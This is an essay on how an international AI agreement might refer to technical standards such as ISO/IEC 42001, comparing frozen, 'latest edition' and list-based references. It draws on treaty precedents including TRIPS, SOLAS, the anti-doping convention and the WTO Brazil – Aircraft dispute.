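# Static versus dynamic reference to AI technical standards in an international agreement

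## What does it mean for a treaty to freeze a standard or follow it?

A technical standard is a document in which specialists set out agreed rules for making a product, testing it or running an organisation. Laws and treaties often refer to standards instead of repeating their contents, which keeps the legal text short and leaves the detail to people who know the field. But standards bodies revise their standards, so drafters must decide which version applies. A static reference fixes one dated version, regardless of later revisions. A dynamic reference follows the standard through its revisions, so the legal duty changes whenever the standard does.

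Governments negotiating an agreement on AI would have to decide early whether to freeze the standards it refers to or follow them as they change. The agreement could refer to the AI standards written by SC 42, a joint subcommittee of two non-governmental bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The choice matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Treaties tend to stay in force for decades, but developers replace these models within months, and a new generation can have abilities that no regulator has dealt with before.

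Take a clause that requires frontier developers to follow ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages the AI it builds or uses. A drafter could write it in three ways:

- "Each developer's AI management system shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023."
- "Each developer's AI management system shall conform to the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001."
- "Each developer's AI management system shall conform to the standards listed by the Conference of the Parties."

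On the day of signature, all three approaches can require the same thing. Suppose that five years later ISO and IEC publish a second edition with stricter rules on testing. If the treaty names the 2023 edition, developers carry on as before until the parties amend the treaty. If it names the latest edition, developers must meet the stricter rules as soon as they are published, even though the parties have not decided anything. If it relies on a list, nothing changes until the Conference of the Parties (the regular meeting of the states that have joined the treaty) puts the new edition on the list.

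### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), usually known as Guide 2, and IEC repeats its definitions in an online dictionary, Electropedia. The Electropedia entry *standard* (2013) defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. So a company's own safety policy is not a standard, however detailed it is. A document that contains only guidelines and no requirements can still be a standard, which is awkward for a treaty clause that begins "shall conform to".

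An edition is one dated version of a standard. In "ISO/IEC 42001:2023" the number identifies the standard and the year identifies the edition. An amendment changes part of an edition. A correction only fixes errors or ambiguities introduced by accident.

Lawyers use the term "dynamic reference" for what standards bodies call an undated reference. It identifies a standard in such a way that later revisions apply "without the need to modify the regulation" (Electropedia, *undated reference*, 2013). A static reference is a dated one. ISO's Guide 2 (1976) already defined undated reference, along with the much looser "general reference", which covers all present or future standards in a field. An AI treaty that required conformity with "international standards on AI safety" would contain a general reference, so it would cover standards that nobody has yet proposed.

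The list in the third sample clause is an indirect reference. The legal text mentions only the list, which an authority can update without amending the text.

### What ISO and IEC advise

*Using and referencing ISO and IEC standards to support public policy*, a brochure ISO announced in *Brand new tools for public policy* (2014), sets out the two organisations' advice to drafters. It is mainly for regulators but describes its methods as available at international level too.

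ISO/IEC say that dated references let everyone see exactly which technical solution the law accepts, which reassures the regulator and helps those who have to comply. They call this the most restrictive kind of reference and associate it with cases where the aims of future editions are uncertain. The drawback is that somebody has to watch for revisions and then change the legal text. Where technology and standards both develop quickly, they warn, dated references "could become obsolete", and other methods may suit better. This seems to be advice against freezing an AI standard, though it assumes that the standard keeps up with the technology.

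An undated reference doesn't need updating, because it automatically applies to each new edition. ISO/IEC suggest the phrase "latest edition of" to make this clear. They still tell regulators to track revisions, which is sensible because a revision can change the duty without changing the text that lawyers normally read.

Their one firm restriction is that a reference to a particular clause, table, figure or annex should always carry a date, because a revision can renumber the document. If a treaty required developers to follow clause 6 of "the latest edition", renumbering could make it require something quite different. Negotiators who want only a standard's section on risk assessment therefore have to cite a named edition. If they want automatic updating, they have to cite the whole document.

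An official list of standards gives drafters some of the benefits of both freezing a standard and following it. ISO/IEC note that the list can date each standard, so readers know which edition is valid and from when, and that only the list has to change when a standard is revised. Europe uses this model in its product law. The model depends on someone keeping the list current and easy to find, which in a treaty would be the job of an assembly of states or a body it's delegated to.

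This advice has hardly changed since ISO/IEC's *Using and referencing ISO and IEC standards for technical regulations* (2007). In 2007 ISO/IEC wrote that the latest edition of a standard represents "the state of the art", whereas in the newer brochure it represents globally agreed best practice within the sector. The two are probably close for a hazardous waste container, the 2007 example, but they may not be for frontier AI, because reaching global agreement on best practice takes time.

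ISO and IEC also offer a hybrid, with the sample wording "ISO/IEC XXXX:2013 (as amended)". This accepts amendments to the 2013 edition, but adopting a new edition still requires a change to the law. The aim is to accept small changes automatically and review large ones, but whether a change appears as an amendment or a new edition doesn't depend only on its size. The current procedural rules, *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), allow at most two separate amendments to a document, and a third must result in a new edition. Before the final vote on an amendment, a committee may also decide to issue a new edition that includes it, for reasons such as cost or users' convenience. The same technical change could therefore bind the parties or not, depending on which form the committee used to publish it.

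Even a dated reference may not freeze everything. When ISO and IEC correct an edition, they publish a corrected version of that same edition, and a treaty should probably state whether it accepts the correction. Standards also refer to one another, and ISO and IEC apply the same convention to those references: "For dated references, only the edition cited applies", while undated references mean the latest edition. A treaty can therefore cite a fixed edition whose undated references still change, so a drafter has to read the standard's list of references before promising that the obligation is fixed.

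ISO and IEC assure regulators that referring to standards does not delegate lawmaking, since a regulator can change its legislation or delete a reference at any time. That argument holds for a national legislature but is less convincing for a treaty, where a party that objects to a reference usually cannot delete it for everyone and has to persuade the others or leave.

### Which edition applies, and whether it is the only way to comply

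People often confuse the decision about which edition of a standard a treaty refers to with the separate decision about what legal effect that edition has.

*Strength of reference*, from Croatia's standards body, HZN, defines a reference as *exclusive* if conformity with the standard is the only way to meet the legal requirement, and *indicative* if it is one way among others. *Standards and Regulations* (2022), a report from ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee that oversees SC 42, adds a weaker category, in which a law mentions a standard but gives it no legal effect. According to the report, an indicative reference usually creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat anyone who meets the standard as having met the law until someone shows otherwise.

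Either strength can be combined with any kind of reference, as these sample clauses show. In them, "Article 5" stands for whatever general duty the treaty sets out.

| | Only way to comply | One accepted way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Developers shall conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023. | The parties shall presume that a developer conforming to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 meets Article 5. |
| Dynamic | Developers shall conform to the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001. | The parties shall presume that a developer conforming to the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001 meets Article 5. |
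| Indirect | Developers shall conform to the standards on the official list. | The parties shall presume that a developer conforming to a standard on the official list meets Article 5. |

The confusion is understandable because, in practice, the way a legal text refers to a standard often goes with a particular legal effect. ISO and IEC observe that naming a standard directly often makes it mandatory, and they advise careful wording where a regulator wants it to stay optional. In their sample clauses, the direct references use "shall conform to", while both list examples create a presumption of compliance.

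How much harm a static or dynamic reference can do depends on whether the standard is the only way to comply or just one accepted way. If an old edition is the only way, every developer must keep doing what the committee thought best years ago, even a developer that has found a better method. If the edition is just one accepted way, that developer can use the better method and prove that it satisfies Article 5. However, a developer can still claim a presumption of compliance by meeting an edition that no longer deals with the risk.

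Dynamic references can likewise be mandatory or optional. If developers must follow the latest edition of a standard, the standards committee in effect changes every developer's duty when it revises the standard. When following the latest edition is optional, a revision changes the conditions of a safe harbour but leaves Article 5 as the parties wrote it. A state that would refuse the mandatory clause might well accept the optional one.

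### How ISO and IEC adopt a new edition

Parties that agree to a dynamic reference are trusting the procedure by which the standard will be revised. The current Directives, which set out that procedure, are recent. ISO (2026) told its members in a circular of 1 May that a single set of rules would replace the separate ISO, IEC and joint-committee supplements from 5 October 2026.

An idea for a standard may spend up to 24 months as a preliminary item. The formal process starts with a proposal, which is put to the committee's participating members (P-members), the national bodies that take an active part in its work. The proposal needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, and four or five members, depending on the size of the committee, must be willing to supply experts. A working group then prepares a draft, which the committee circulates for comment until its chair judges that there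 is consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition does not give the opponents a veto.

Next, all national bodies vote on an enquiry draft for 12 weeks. If it passes and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. Otherwise, there is usually a six-week vote on a final draft, with no further technical changes allowed. The rules allow a project 36 months to reach this approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. A revision of an existing standard goes through the same drafting and voting stages, but the committee can decide to start one without a new proposal ballot.

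Both votes use the same two tests. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions do not count. If only P-members vote, the quarter rule decides the result. A vote of 21 to 9 passes the two-thirds test, but the draft fails because 30% of the votes are negative. The two-thirds rule matters when many other bodies vote. If the P-members split 19 to 11 and 20 outside bodies all vote yes, only 22% of the votes are negative, but the draft still fails because fewer than two-thirds of the P-members, who did the work on it, voted in favour.

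Each country has one vote in joint ISO and IEC committees, regardless of its size or the size of its AI industry. But a national standards body casts that vote. The body may be public, private or a mixture, and ISO/IEC state that national positions "are not necessarily government positions". If 40 votes are cast, a new edition can pass despite ten objections. All ten could come from parties to the treaty, and a mandatory dynamic reference would still bind those states to the new edition. ISO/IEC count a negative vote only if technical comments accompany it, so a national body that objects to the effect on a treaty obligation would have to find a technical objection.

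### Review, confirmation and withdrawal

The committee has to keep a standard under review after publication. The new Directives organise this around a *stability date*, until which users can expect the text to stay the same. For a first edition, this date can be at most five years away. Before it arrives, the committee decides whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard. Each confirmation can set a new date up to 12 years ahead, and ISO/IEC do not limit the number of confirmations or the total life of a standard. The committee can also start a revision early if it thinks one is necessary. According to ISO, stability dates will replace the older process of systematic review from 1 May 2027.

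The usual argument for dynamic reference is weaker because a committee can review an old standard and confirm it without change. "The latest edition" means the latest one published, which can be old. The 2004 edition of Guide 2 came up for review in 2024, and ISO/IEC confirmed it unchanged, so a law citing "the latest edition" of Guide 2 still refers to the 2004 text. This does little harm because Guide 2 is a vocabulary. But an AI safety standard could also go unrevised if its committee were divided or short of experts, and a dynamic reference would then do no better than a static one.

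The sample clauses do not say what happens if a standard is withdrawn. A committee can withdraw a standard it no longer considers valid, and if it decides by correspondence, the ballot must last at least six weeks. A static reference would still identify the withdrawn text. A dynamic reference would have no current edition to follow, and the parties could reasonably disagree about whether the last edition still bound them or the duty had lapsed. If the treaty uses a list, the Conference of the Parties can at least record its answer there.

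## How have earlier treaties tied themselves to outside rules that change?

Earlier treaties covering patents, dangerous goods, doping, shipping and export credit rely on rules that another body writes and revises. In each field, the drafters had to decide how much of that body's future work to accept in advance, and their answers differed widely.

### Fixing a version

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS (1994), contains a clear static reference. Article 2 obliges members to comply with "Articles 1 through 12, and Article 19, of the Paris Convention (1967)". The Paris Convention, a much older treaty on patents, trade marks and other industrial property, exists in several versions, and a footnote in TRIPS specifies that the 1967 version is the Stockholm Act of 14 July 1967. TRIPS fixes the version of the Berne Convention on copyright in the same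 way, defining "Berne Convention (1971)" as the Paris Act of 24 July 1971.

The footnote also defines "Paris Convention", without a year, as a name for the treaty in general. The drafters could therefore choose between a dated and an undated term, and they used the dated one in the clause that creates the duty. If the parties to the Paris Convention adopted a new text, the duties of WTO members under TRIPS would not change until those members amended TRIPS.

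Freezing the Paris and Berne texts in TRIPS had little downside. They were 27 and 23 years old when governments concluded the agreement, so everyone knew how they worked in practice. TRIPS also cites individual articles, which calls for a fixed text for the same reason that ISO and IEC want a date whenever a law cites one clause of a standard. TRIPS is therefore good evidence for freezing a settled text, but weak evidence for freezing a new one.

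The European agreement on carrying dangerous goods by road, ADR, uses static references even though the standards it cites change. Its annexes contain tables of dated ISO and European (EN) standards for equipment such as gas cylinders, with start and end dates for each edition. For example, suppose a table lists the 2015 edition of a cylinder standard with no end date, and a new edition comes out in 2024. The next time the parties revise the annexes, they add a row for the 2024 edition and give the 2015 edition an end date, say 31 December 2028. Until then, a manufacturer can get a new design approved under either edition, and afterwards only under the newer one.

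The table works much like the official lists that ISO and IEC describe, and the parties to ADR keep it current. It adds a period when both the older and newer editions are accepted, so manufacturers know years ahead when the older one will no longer be accepted.

### Several answers in one treaty

UNESCO's *International Convention Against Doping in Sport* (2005) is an unusually useful precedent because it gives different legal effects to several documents from the same outside body, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). WADA is a foundation under Swiss law that writes a general Code, a list of prohibited substances and methods, and technical standards for laboratories and for testing.

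The convention's reference to the Code is static because it defines the Code as the text that WADA adopted in Copenhagen on 5 March 2003. The states commit themselves only to "the principles of the Code", and the text of the Code sits in an appendix "for information purposes". When WADA rewrites the Code, the states must still follow the principles of the 2003 version. The fixed date probably has a limited effect, because principles tend to survive revisions that change a lot of detail.

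The convention refers to "the most current version" of the laboratory and testing standards, which is a dynamic reference. However, Article 4 states that the appendices do not create binding obligations under international law. The drafters were willing to accept WADA's future changes to these standards because the standards did not bind the states.

The Prohibited List is binding, and it has to change often because athletes find new drugs. The list forms an annex, which Article 4 makes an integral part of the treaty, and Article 34 sets up a special procedure for updating it:

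1. WADA changes the list and informs UNESCO's Director-General, who notifies all parties of the change as a proposed amendment.
2. The parties have 45 days to object. Unless two-thirds of them do so, the convention treats the amendment as approved.
3. The Director-General notifies the parties of the approval, and the new list takes effect 45 days later.
4. A party that has given notice in the meantime that it does not accept the change stays bound by the old list.

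This is tacit acceptance, in which states that do not object are treated as consenting. If the convention had 150 parties, an ordinary amendment would need the consent of 75 within six months to reach the Conference of Parties, then two-thirds of the votes there, and then ratification by 100 states. It would bind only the states that ratified it. A change to the list, by contrast, would be accepted unless 100 states objected, although any state that objected could still opt out.

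The procedure has changed the list at least once without any state having to ratify the change. When the British government printed the convention in 2012, it attached the list valid from 1 January 2012 in place of the one from 2006.

WADA also words its list to cover new drugs. The 2012 edition bans, at all times, any drug that the rest of the list does not cover and that no government health authority has approved for human treatment. This includes designer drugs that did not exist when WADA wrote the list. It's an attractive model for dangerous AI capabilities that nobody has thought of yet, but it relies on health authorities already approving drugs, and governments have no comparable register of approved AI capabilities.

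The opt-out is harder to carry over to an AI agreement. If a country with few elite athletes refuses a change to the Prohibited List, the effect on sport is small. But only a few countries have frontier AI developers, and if one of them opted out of a stricter rule, the rule might not bind the companies it was meant for.

### Following a code through the treaty's own procedure

SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, is the main treaty on the safety of merchant ships. Much of its detail is in separate codes adopted by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), such as those on chemical tankers, gas carriers and high-speed craft. SOLAS makes these codes binding "as amended", provided that each amendment passes SOLAS's own amendment procedure. The reference is therefore much less dynamic than the words "as amended" suggest, because changing a code requires the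 same steps as changing the convention's technical rules.

The system keeps moving because those steps are fairly light. SOLAS also uses tacit acceptance, under its Article VIII. Once two-thirds of the parties present and voting in IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopt an amendment, it counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if the committee so decides. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after acceptance for every state that has not objected.

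So a third of the parties can block a change to SOLAS, whereas blocking a change to the Prohibited List takes two-thirds. The tonnage rule also lets the biggest shipping nations jointly block a change, however few they are. But under the normal rules a SOLAS amendment needs at least 18 months from the start of the acceptance period to entry into force, while the anti-doping procedure can finish in about three months.

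IMO (2001) set out how its treaties should word references to other documents in resolution A.911(22), which replaced an earlier circular, MSC/Circ.930. The resolution aimed to make the wording uniform so that readers could tell from a clause whether the document it mentions is binding. It is the closest thing to a drafting manual for this problem, and it explicitly covers ISO and IEC standards.

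| Status of the outside document | Wording that IMO recommends | What has to happen when the document changes |
|---|---|---|
| Binding code | The convention names the code and provides that its requirements "shall be treated as mandatory" | The change passes the convention's amendment procedure |
| IMO performance standard | "not inferior to those adopted by the Organization" | An IMO committee adopts the new standard, and the Secretariat can update the footnote that identifies it |
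| ISO or IEC standard used as a performance standard | "not inferior to those acceptable to the Organization", with the edition in a footnote | An IMO committee approves the new edition, and the footnote changes |
| Recommendation | "taking into account the recommendations developed by the Organization" | The Secretariat can update the footnote |

If IMO's members want an ISO or IEC standard to be fully mandatory, a committee first has to adopt it by resolution, and the standard then follows the path in the first row. If they only want it as a benchmark, the footnote must give the edition, and a revised edition counts only after the committee has approved it. A vote in ISO does not directly change a shipowner's duties on either path. IMO has long relied on industry standards, yet it chose dated references and committee approval, even though shipping standards are far more settled than those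 for AI.

IMO states that the convention's footnotes are not part of its authentic text and that the standards in them are not mandatory for treaty purposes, but governments must still set national standards that are at least as good. The named standard is therefore a minimum, which IMO can raise without amending the treaty and which any government may exceed. New performance standards should normally take effect no sooner than six months after adoption, to give industry some warning.

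IMO also warns drafters against self-contradictory phrases such as "shall comply with the recommendations". For a code that uses "should" throughout, IMO's solution is to state in the convention itself that the code's requirements are mandatory. If an AI treaty did this with a guidance standard, it would make all of the standard's advice legally binding at once, and the standard's drafters may not have worded it with that in mind.

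### Following whatever states generally accept

The most important references in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) describe outside rules in general terms, without naming a document. Under Article 211, for example, a state's pollution laws for ships flying its flag must have at least the same effect as "generally accepted international rules and standards". The drafters expected these rules to come mostly from IMO and to change over the decades. This is close to what ISO's Guide 2 calls a general reference.

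Because the clause covers only "generally accepted" rules, a new rule takes effect through it only when enough states have taken it up, not when a committee publishes it. This protects states against surprising revisions, but leaves them to argue about how many states are enough and whether a state that rejected a rule can be bound by it because most others accepted it. In shipping, the argument is often manageable because anyone can count the parties to a SOLAS-type convention and the tonnage under their flags. No similar count would be possible for AI unless governments began to record which standards they accept.

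### Which version applies if the treaty does not specify one?

Suppose an AI treaty refers to "ISO/IEC 42001" without giving a year, specifying the "latest edition" or including a list. ISO and IEC then publish a second edition, and one state accuses another of failing to enforce it. ISO and IEC would read the undated reference as meaning the latest edition. But a tribunal would apply the law of treaties, under which standards bodies' practice is at most evidence of what the parties meant.

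Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. They must also consider any later agreement between the parties on the treaty's meaning, any later practice that shows such agreement, and other rules of international law that apply between the parties. Article 32 lets them use the negotiating history to confirm the result, or to settle the meaning if Article 31 leaves it obscure or produces a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

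Neither article settles whether a treaty's words keep the meaning they had at signature. According to Nolte's *First report on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2013), the UN's International Law Commission considered a rule on this while drafting the Vienna Convention, but left it out because a comprehensive rule "would present difficulties".

The traditional view favours a treaty's original meaning. It goes back to the arbitrator Max Huber, who held in the Island of Palmas case (1928) that a tribunal must judge a fact by the law in force when the fact occurred. The International Court of Justice followed this approach in 1952, when it interpreted the word "dispute" in an 1836 treaty by asking what the word had meant in Morocco at that time. On this view, an undated reference to ISO/IEC 42001 would mean the edition that existed when the states concluded the treaty.

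The best authority for the opposite result is the International Court of Justice's 2009 judgment in *Navigational and Related Rights*. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate Nicaragua's San Juan River "con objetos de comercio" (for the purposes of commerce). Nicaragua argued that "commerce" meant trade in goods in 1858, so Costa Rican boats could not carry tourists. Costa Rica argued for a reading broad enough to include contact between riverside villages and visits by officials.

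The Court rejected both. It accepted that the parties' intention in 1858 governs, but said they may have intended a word to have a meaning "capable of evolving". As a general rule, it presumes this intention when the parties used a generic term whose meaning they must have known was likely to change, and concluded the treaty for a very long period or without an end date. "Commerce" refers to a whole class of activity, and the 1858 treaty had no time limit, so the present meaning applied. Costa Rica could therefore carry paying passengers, including tourists. The commerce clause did not cover government vessels providing free public services, because those services are not commerce even in the modern sense.

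*Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011), a commentary on the judgment, describes the Court's position on generic terms as "unambiguously clear". It is much less clear whether "ISO/IEC 42001" is a generic term. A standard's number identifies one particular document, so it looks more like a name than a term for a class of activity. The argument for an evolving meaning would be much stronger if the treaty referred to "AI risk management standards". A treaty on AI would probably have no end date, which would satisfy the second condition.

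Nolte sorts the cases into two groups. Those that keep the original meaning mostly involve specific terms in boundary treaties, such as "watershed" or "main channel", where a shift in vocabulary should not move a border. Those that accept an evolving meaning involve terms that depend on their context. But he also cites the Iron Rhine arbitration (2005), about an old railway right between Belgium and the Netherlands, in which the tribunal accepted that even rather technical rules might need an evolving interpretation, partly because the arrangement had to remain workable. A state that wanted the newest edition of an AI standard to apply would surely rely on that case. Nolte concludes that if a presumption in favour of the original meaning still exists, it "is not a strong presumption", and that the list of exceptions is open.

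The parties' later conduct can also decide the matter. In the San Juan case, Judge Skotnikov thought the meaning of "commerce" had not evolved by itself, but he reached the same result because Nicaragua had allowed tourist boats for at least a decade without protest. If every party to an AI treaty enforced the second edition of a standard for years, a tribunal could infer that all had agreed to it. That is little help right after a revision, when developers most need to know which text applies.

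Treating a new edition as an evolved meaning raises a further difficulty. The meaning of "commerce" changed gradually through the usage of millions of people, and no one could steer it, whereas a committee changes the meaning of "ISO/IEC 42001" on the day it publishes a new text. If the treaty follows that change, the committee gains a power over the parties. Neither the San Juan judgment nor the older cases dealt with that problem.

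### Brazil – Aircraft and the "successor undertaking"

In 2001, a WTO panel considered whether a treaty's reference to outside rules includes later changes to them, in a dispute over subsidies for regional jets. Brazil's PROEX III programme paid banks to lend more cheaply to buyers of Brazilian-made planes. Canada argued that this was a prohibited export subsidy under the WTO's subsidies agreement. The case was Canada's second request for a review under Article 21.5 of the WTO's dispute rules, the procedure for checking whether a losing country has complied with a ruling.

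Brazil relied on an exception in the second paragraph of item (k) in an annex to the subsidies agreement. Under this exception, export credit is not a prohibited subsidy if it conforms to the interest rate provisions of a certain "international undertaking on official export credits". The clause identifies this undertaking by its membership in 1979 and adds, in brackets, "or a successor undertaking which has been adopted by those original Members". Both sides agreed that the clause refers to the Arrangement on export credits of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Any WTO member that applies the interest rate provisions in practice can use the exception, even if it does not take part in the Arrangement.

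Brazil and Canada disagreed about which version of the Arrangement the clause referred to. Brazil argued for the 1992 version, which was in force when the subsidies agreement took effect on 1 January 1995. Canada argued for the 1998 version, which was current at the time of the dispute. The European Communities, a third party in the case, described the clause as a "dynamic reference".

The panel ruled for the 1998 text. Brazil claimed that "has been adopted" meant adopted by 1995. The panel replied that the agreement exists to inform members of their rights and duties when they consult it, so the present tense normally refers to the time of reading, not the time of drafting. The words "has been adopted" were still needed to exclude drafts and proposals. Brazil's reading would also have excluded a country that joined the Arrangement after 1995, which the panel thought the drafters could not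 have intended.

The panel then had to decide which text "successor" meant, since the 1992 and 1998 texts had both succeeded the 1979 one. It held that members could not choose for themselves, because a complainant would pick the strictest version and a defendant the most generous. The latest adopted version was the only sensible candidate. If the drafters had wanted the 1992 text, which already existed during the negotiations, they could have named it.

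The history of the clause supported the same reading. The Subsidies Code of 1979, a forerunner of the WTO rules, had used almost identical words when the Arrangement had no successor. The phrase must therefore have been meant to cover future successors from the beginning.

Brazil's best argument was that the panel's reading would allow a handful of countries to "perpetually legislate on behalf of the overwhelming majority of the membership". Most WTO members were not eligible to join the OECD. Yet the OECD participants could reshape the exception to suit their own lending practices and exclude those of their competitors, without having to notify the WTO. Brazil called this result absurd and said it bypassed the WTO's rules for amending its agreements.

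The panel conceded that the participants could change the scope of the exception without the consent of the other WTO members, that the clause was "unusual", and that the participants might conceivably abuse their power. But it did not find the result manifestly absurd. In its view, the drafters could reasonably have trusted the participants' greater expertise, or have decided not to "freeze" the exception while the Arrangement was still developing. It also saw no evasion of the amendment rules, since all WTO members had agreed to the clause. If the participants abused their position, the other members' remedy was to renegotiate the clause.

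A state that comes to regret a dynamic reference in an AI treaty should not expect relief from a tribunal, so any protection has to be in the text.

The panel's discussion of the successor clause has limits as a precedent. The panel had already found that PROEX III did not oblige Brazil to grant a prohibited subsidy, and it noted that it could have stopped there. It went on to discuss the clause partly to help the WTO's Appellate Body in case of an appeal, but no Appellate Body report followed, according to a WTO case summary. Members adopted the panel's report on 23 August 2001.

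The clause also contained the word "successor", which a bare reference to ISO/IEC 42001 would not. The panel remarked that the drafters could have named the 1992 text. With a bare reference, a state that favours the old edition would answer that the parties could have added "latest edition" or "or its successor" if they had wanted later editions. I can't see a principled reason why either argument should always win.

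Finally, item (k) is a safe harbour, not a duty. A tribunal might want clearer wording before finding that states had agreed to let an outside body rewrite a mandatory rule.

### How far these precedents fit AI

In most of these treaties, the states bound to follow the outside text also had substantial influence over its content. IMO's members write the SOLAS codes. The OECD participants were WTO members, though Brazil's complaint shows that this does little to reassure states outside the group. WADA is a foundation, but the anti-doping convention supports splitting its core budget equally between governments and the Olympic Movement, which gives governments some influence. Where the text came from an industry body, as with the ISO standards in ADR and in IMO's guidance, the drafters cited dated editions and had the parties or a committee approve each new one.

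None of the treaties described here automatically binds states to every new edition of an ISO or IEC standard. An AI treaty that required conformity with "the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001" would go beyond all of them. As the WTO panel pointed out, states may agree to unusual things, so this wouldn't make the clause unlawful, but its supporters could not present it as normal treaty practice.

The age of the referenced text also matters. By 1995 the OECD Arrangement had been changed in 1987, 1991 and 1994, so those drafting the subsidies agreement had some idea of what a revision looked like. ISO/IEC 42001 first appeared in 2023. Negotiators would have little evidence of how well it works if they fixed the current version, and no past revisions to judge by if they agreed to follow later ones.

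AI standards may also need a different kind of change from the standards in these earlier treaties. A new entry on the Prohibited List is usually another drug, which laboratories can look for in much the same way as the last one, and a new edition of a cylinder standard still deals with cylinders. A new generation of frontier models may bring a danger for which the existing standard has no test, and experts would first have to work out how to measure it. Tacit acceptance can shorten the wait between a finished rule and a binding one to about three months, but it doesn't help experts write the rule any faster.

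## Can a state bind itself to a text that has not been written yet?

International law allows a state to bind itself to a text that has not been written yet. In the Brazilian regional jet dispute, the WTO panel accepted a clause that let a small group of countries keep changing an exception, because every WTO member had agreed to the clause. A treaty that required developers to follow the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001 would be valid for the same reason. It is harder to say whether a government should accept such a clause, and whether its own courts and regulators would apply an edition published after it joined the treaty.

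### Is consent to a procedure enough?

A parliament that approves the treaty can read only the edition of the standard that exists at the time. Later editions would be written by SC 42, which is not a party to the treaty and is not accountable to any parliament. Among the national standards bodies that vote in SC 42, China's is a government agency, but the United States' (ANSI) is a private non-profit organisation and Germany's (DIN) is a private association. The treaty could therefore require the US government to comply with an edition that it opposed and ANSI supported.

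The usual argument for binding a state to later versions of a standard is that it agreed to the dynamic reference. In the Wimbledon case (1923), Germany argued that a treaty opening the Kiel Canal to shipping could not take away its sovereign right, as a neutral, to turn back a ship carrying arms. The Permanent Court of International Justice answered that the right to enter into international engagements is itself an attribute of sovereignty. But Germany could read the canal clause before it signed. A state that accepts a dynamic reference consents to a procedure, so the value of its consent depends on how much that procedure can change its obligations. SC 42 is unlikely to turn a management standard into a ban on large models, but it could quite easily add an expensive testing requirement or remove one that a party had counted on.

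Supporters also point out that states can influence the text, but that influence is uneven. A government can send experts and lobby its standards body, but a country with few AI specialists will have much less say in the drafting than others, despite its equal vote. State influence may also weaken the qualities that made the standard attractive. ISO and IEC describe their standards as voluntary and say that they do not seek to drive public policy, and committee experts write with that in mind. If each revision changed the treaty duties of dozens of states, governments would have good reason to instruct their standards bodies how to vote, which would probably make the committee slower and more political.

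The last part of the reply, that an unhappy state can object or leave, does not always hold. A bare "latest edition" clause has no procedure for objecting, so drafters would have to add one. Leaving may also be impossible. Under the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty without a withdrawal clause can generally leave only if the parties meant to allow it, the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, or all the other parties agree. Even where the treaty allows withdrawal, a state would have to give up every promise the others had made in order to escape one revision.

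### Why it matters who can delete the reference

*Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Dorf, 2008) discusses laws that adopt another polity's law so that changes there automatically apply at home. Dorf does not treat the practice as improper. It is widespread, and it can save the cost of making laws, produce better rules and solve collective action problems. But it delegates lawmaking power, and Dorf argues that the delegation is more serious the harder it is to revoke. As the formal and practical barriers to revocation rise, the arrangement comes closer to giving up sovereignty, which for a democracy also means a loss of self-government.

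An American state that bases its income tax on the federal definition of income gives Congress some power over its revenue. If the state dislikes a change Congress makes, its legislature can drop the federal definition at the next session. A treaty party has no such option, and Dorf thinks the problem is most acute when nation states delegate to a supranational body. They have to make the delegation irrevocable, or nearly so, to get the benefits of cooperation.

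This is a problem for an AI agreement. A government would accept limits on its own developers largely because rival governments could not easily drop theirs. The limits would be worth less to everyone if each party could reject any edition it found inconvenient. But if no party can reject an edition, all of them are bound by it even if it is bad. Dorf accepts that giving member states a seat in the body that makes the rules reduces the democratic loss, though not completely. Governments have less than that in SC 42, where the seats belong to standards bodies.

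His argument does not fully apply to technical standards. He is writing about law made by other jurisdictions, which can cover almost anything, whereas a standard has a limited scope and usually deals with matters on which most legislators have no view. However, a standards committee has no voters to answer to, as a foreign legislature does.

A static reference also limits democratic choice. Hohnerlein observes in *Treaty rigidity and domestic democracy* that treaties are unusually hard to change because an amendment needs a new consensus among the parties. This conflicts with a new majority's power to revise the laws of the last one. A parliament elected in 2035 that inherited a duty to follow the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 would be bound by its predecessors, rather than by a standards committee as under a dynamic reference. Those predecessors could at least read what they were accepting,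 but that would be little help if the edition had aged badly.

ISO and IEC base their assurance that a reference delegates no lawmaking on the regulator's power to delete that reference, and Dorf worries least when the regulator has that power. ISO and IEC add that a regulator who refers to standards makes use of "the existing consensus at international level", and they advise regulators to check that a standard is fit for its regulatory purpose. Both points assume that the text already exists, because there is no consensus yet on a future edition and regulators cannot check whether it is fit for purpose.

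A national regulator can make up for this by reading each new edition, so the assurance is sound for static references and tolerable for dynamic ones in national law. The assurance fails for a treaty that makes the latest edition mandatory, because a party must follow the new text even if it finds it unsuitable.

### American regulators may adopt only the edition they approved

A treaty can bind a state towards other states without creating a rule that the state's own courts will enforce. *The Law of Treaties* (Binder and Brölmann, 2018) collects national rulings on this difference. One is a 2003 Polish customs case about a treaty that Poland was applying provisionally but had neither ratified nor officially published. The court held that the treaty's force in international relations did not make it binding within the Polish legal order.

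Domestic law matters a great deal for frontier AI because companies have to change what they do. Several of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, so a dynamic clause that did not work in American law would fail to reach much of the industry it was meant to govern.

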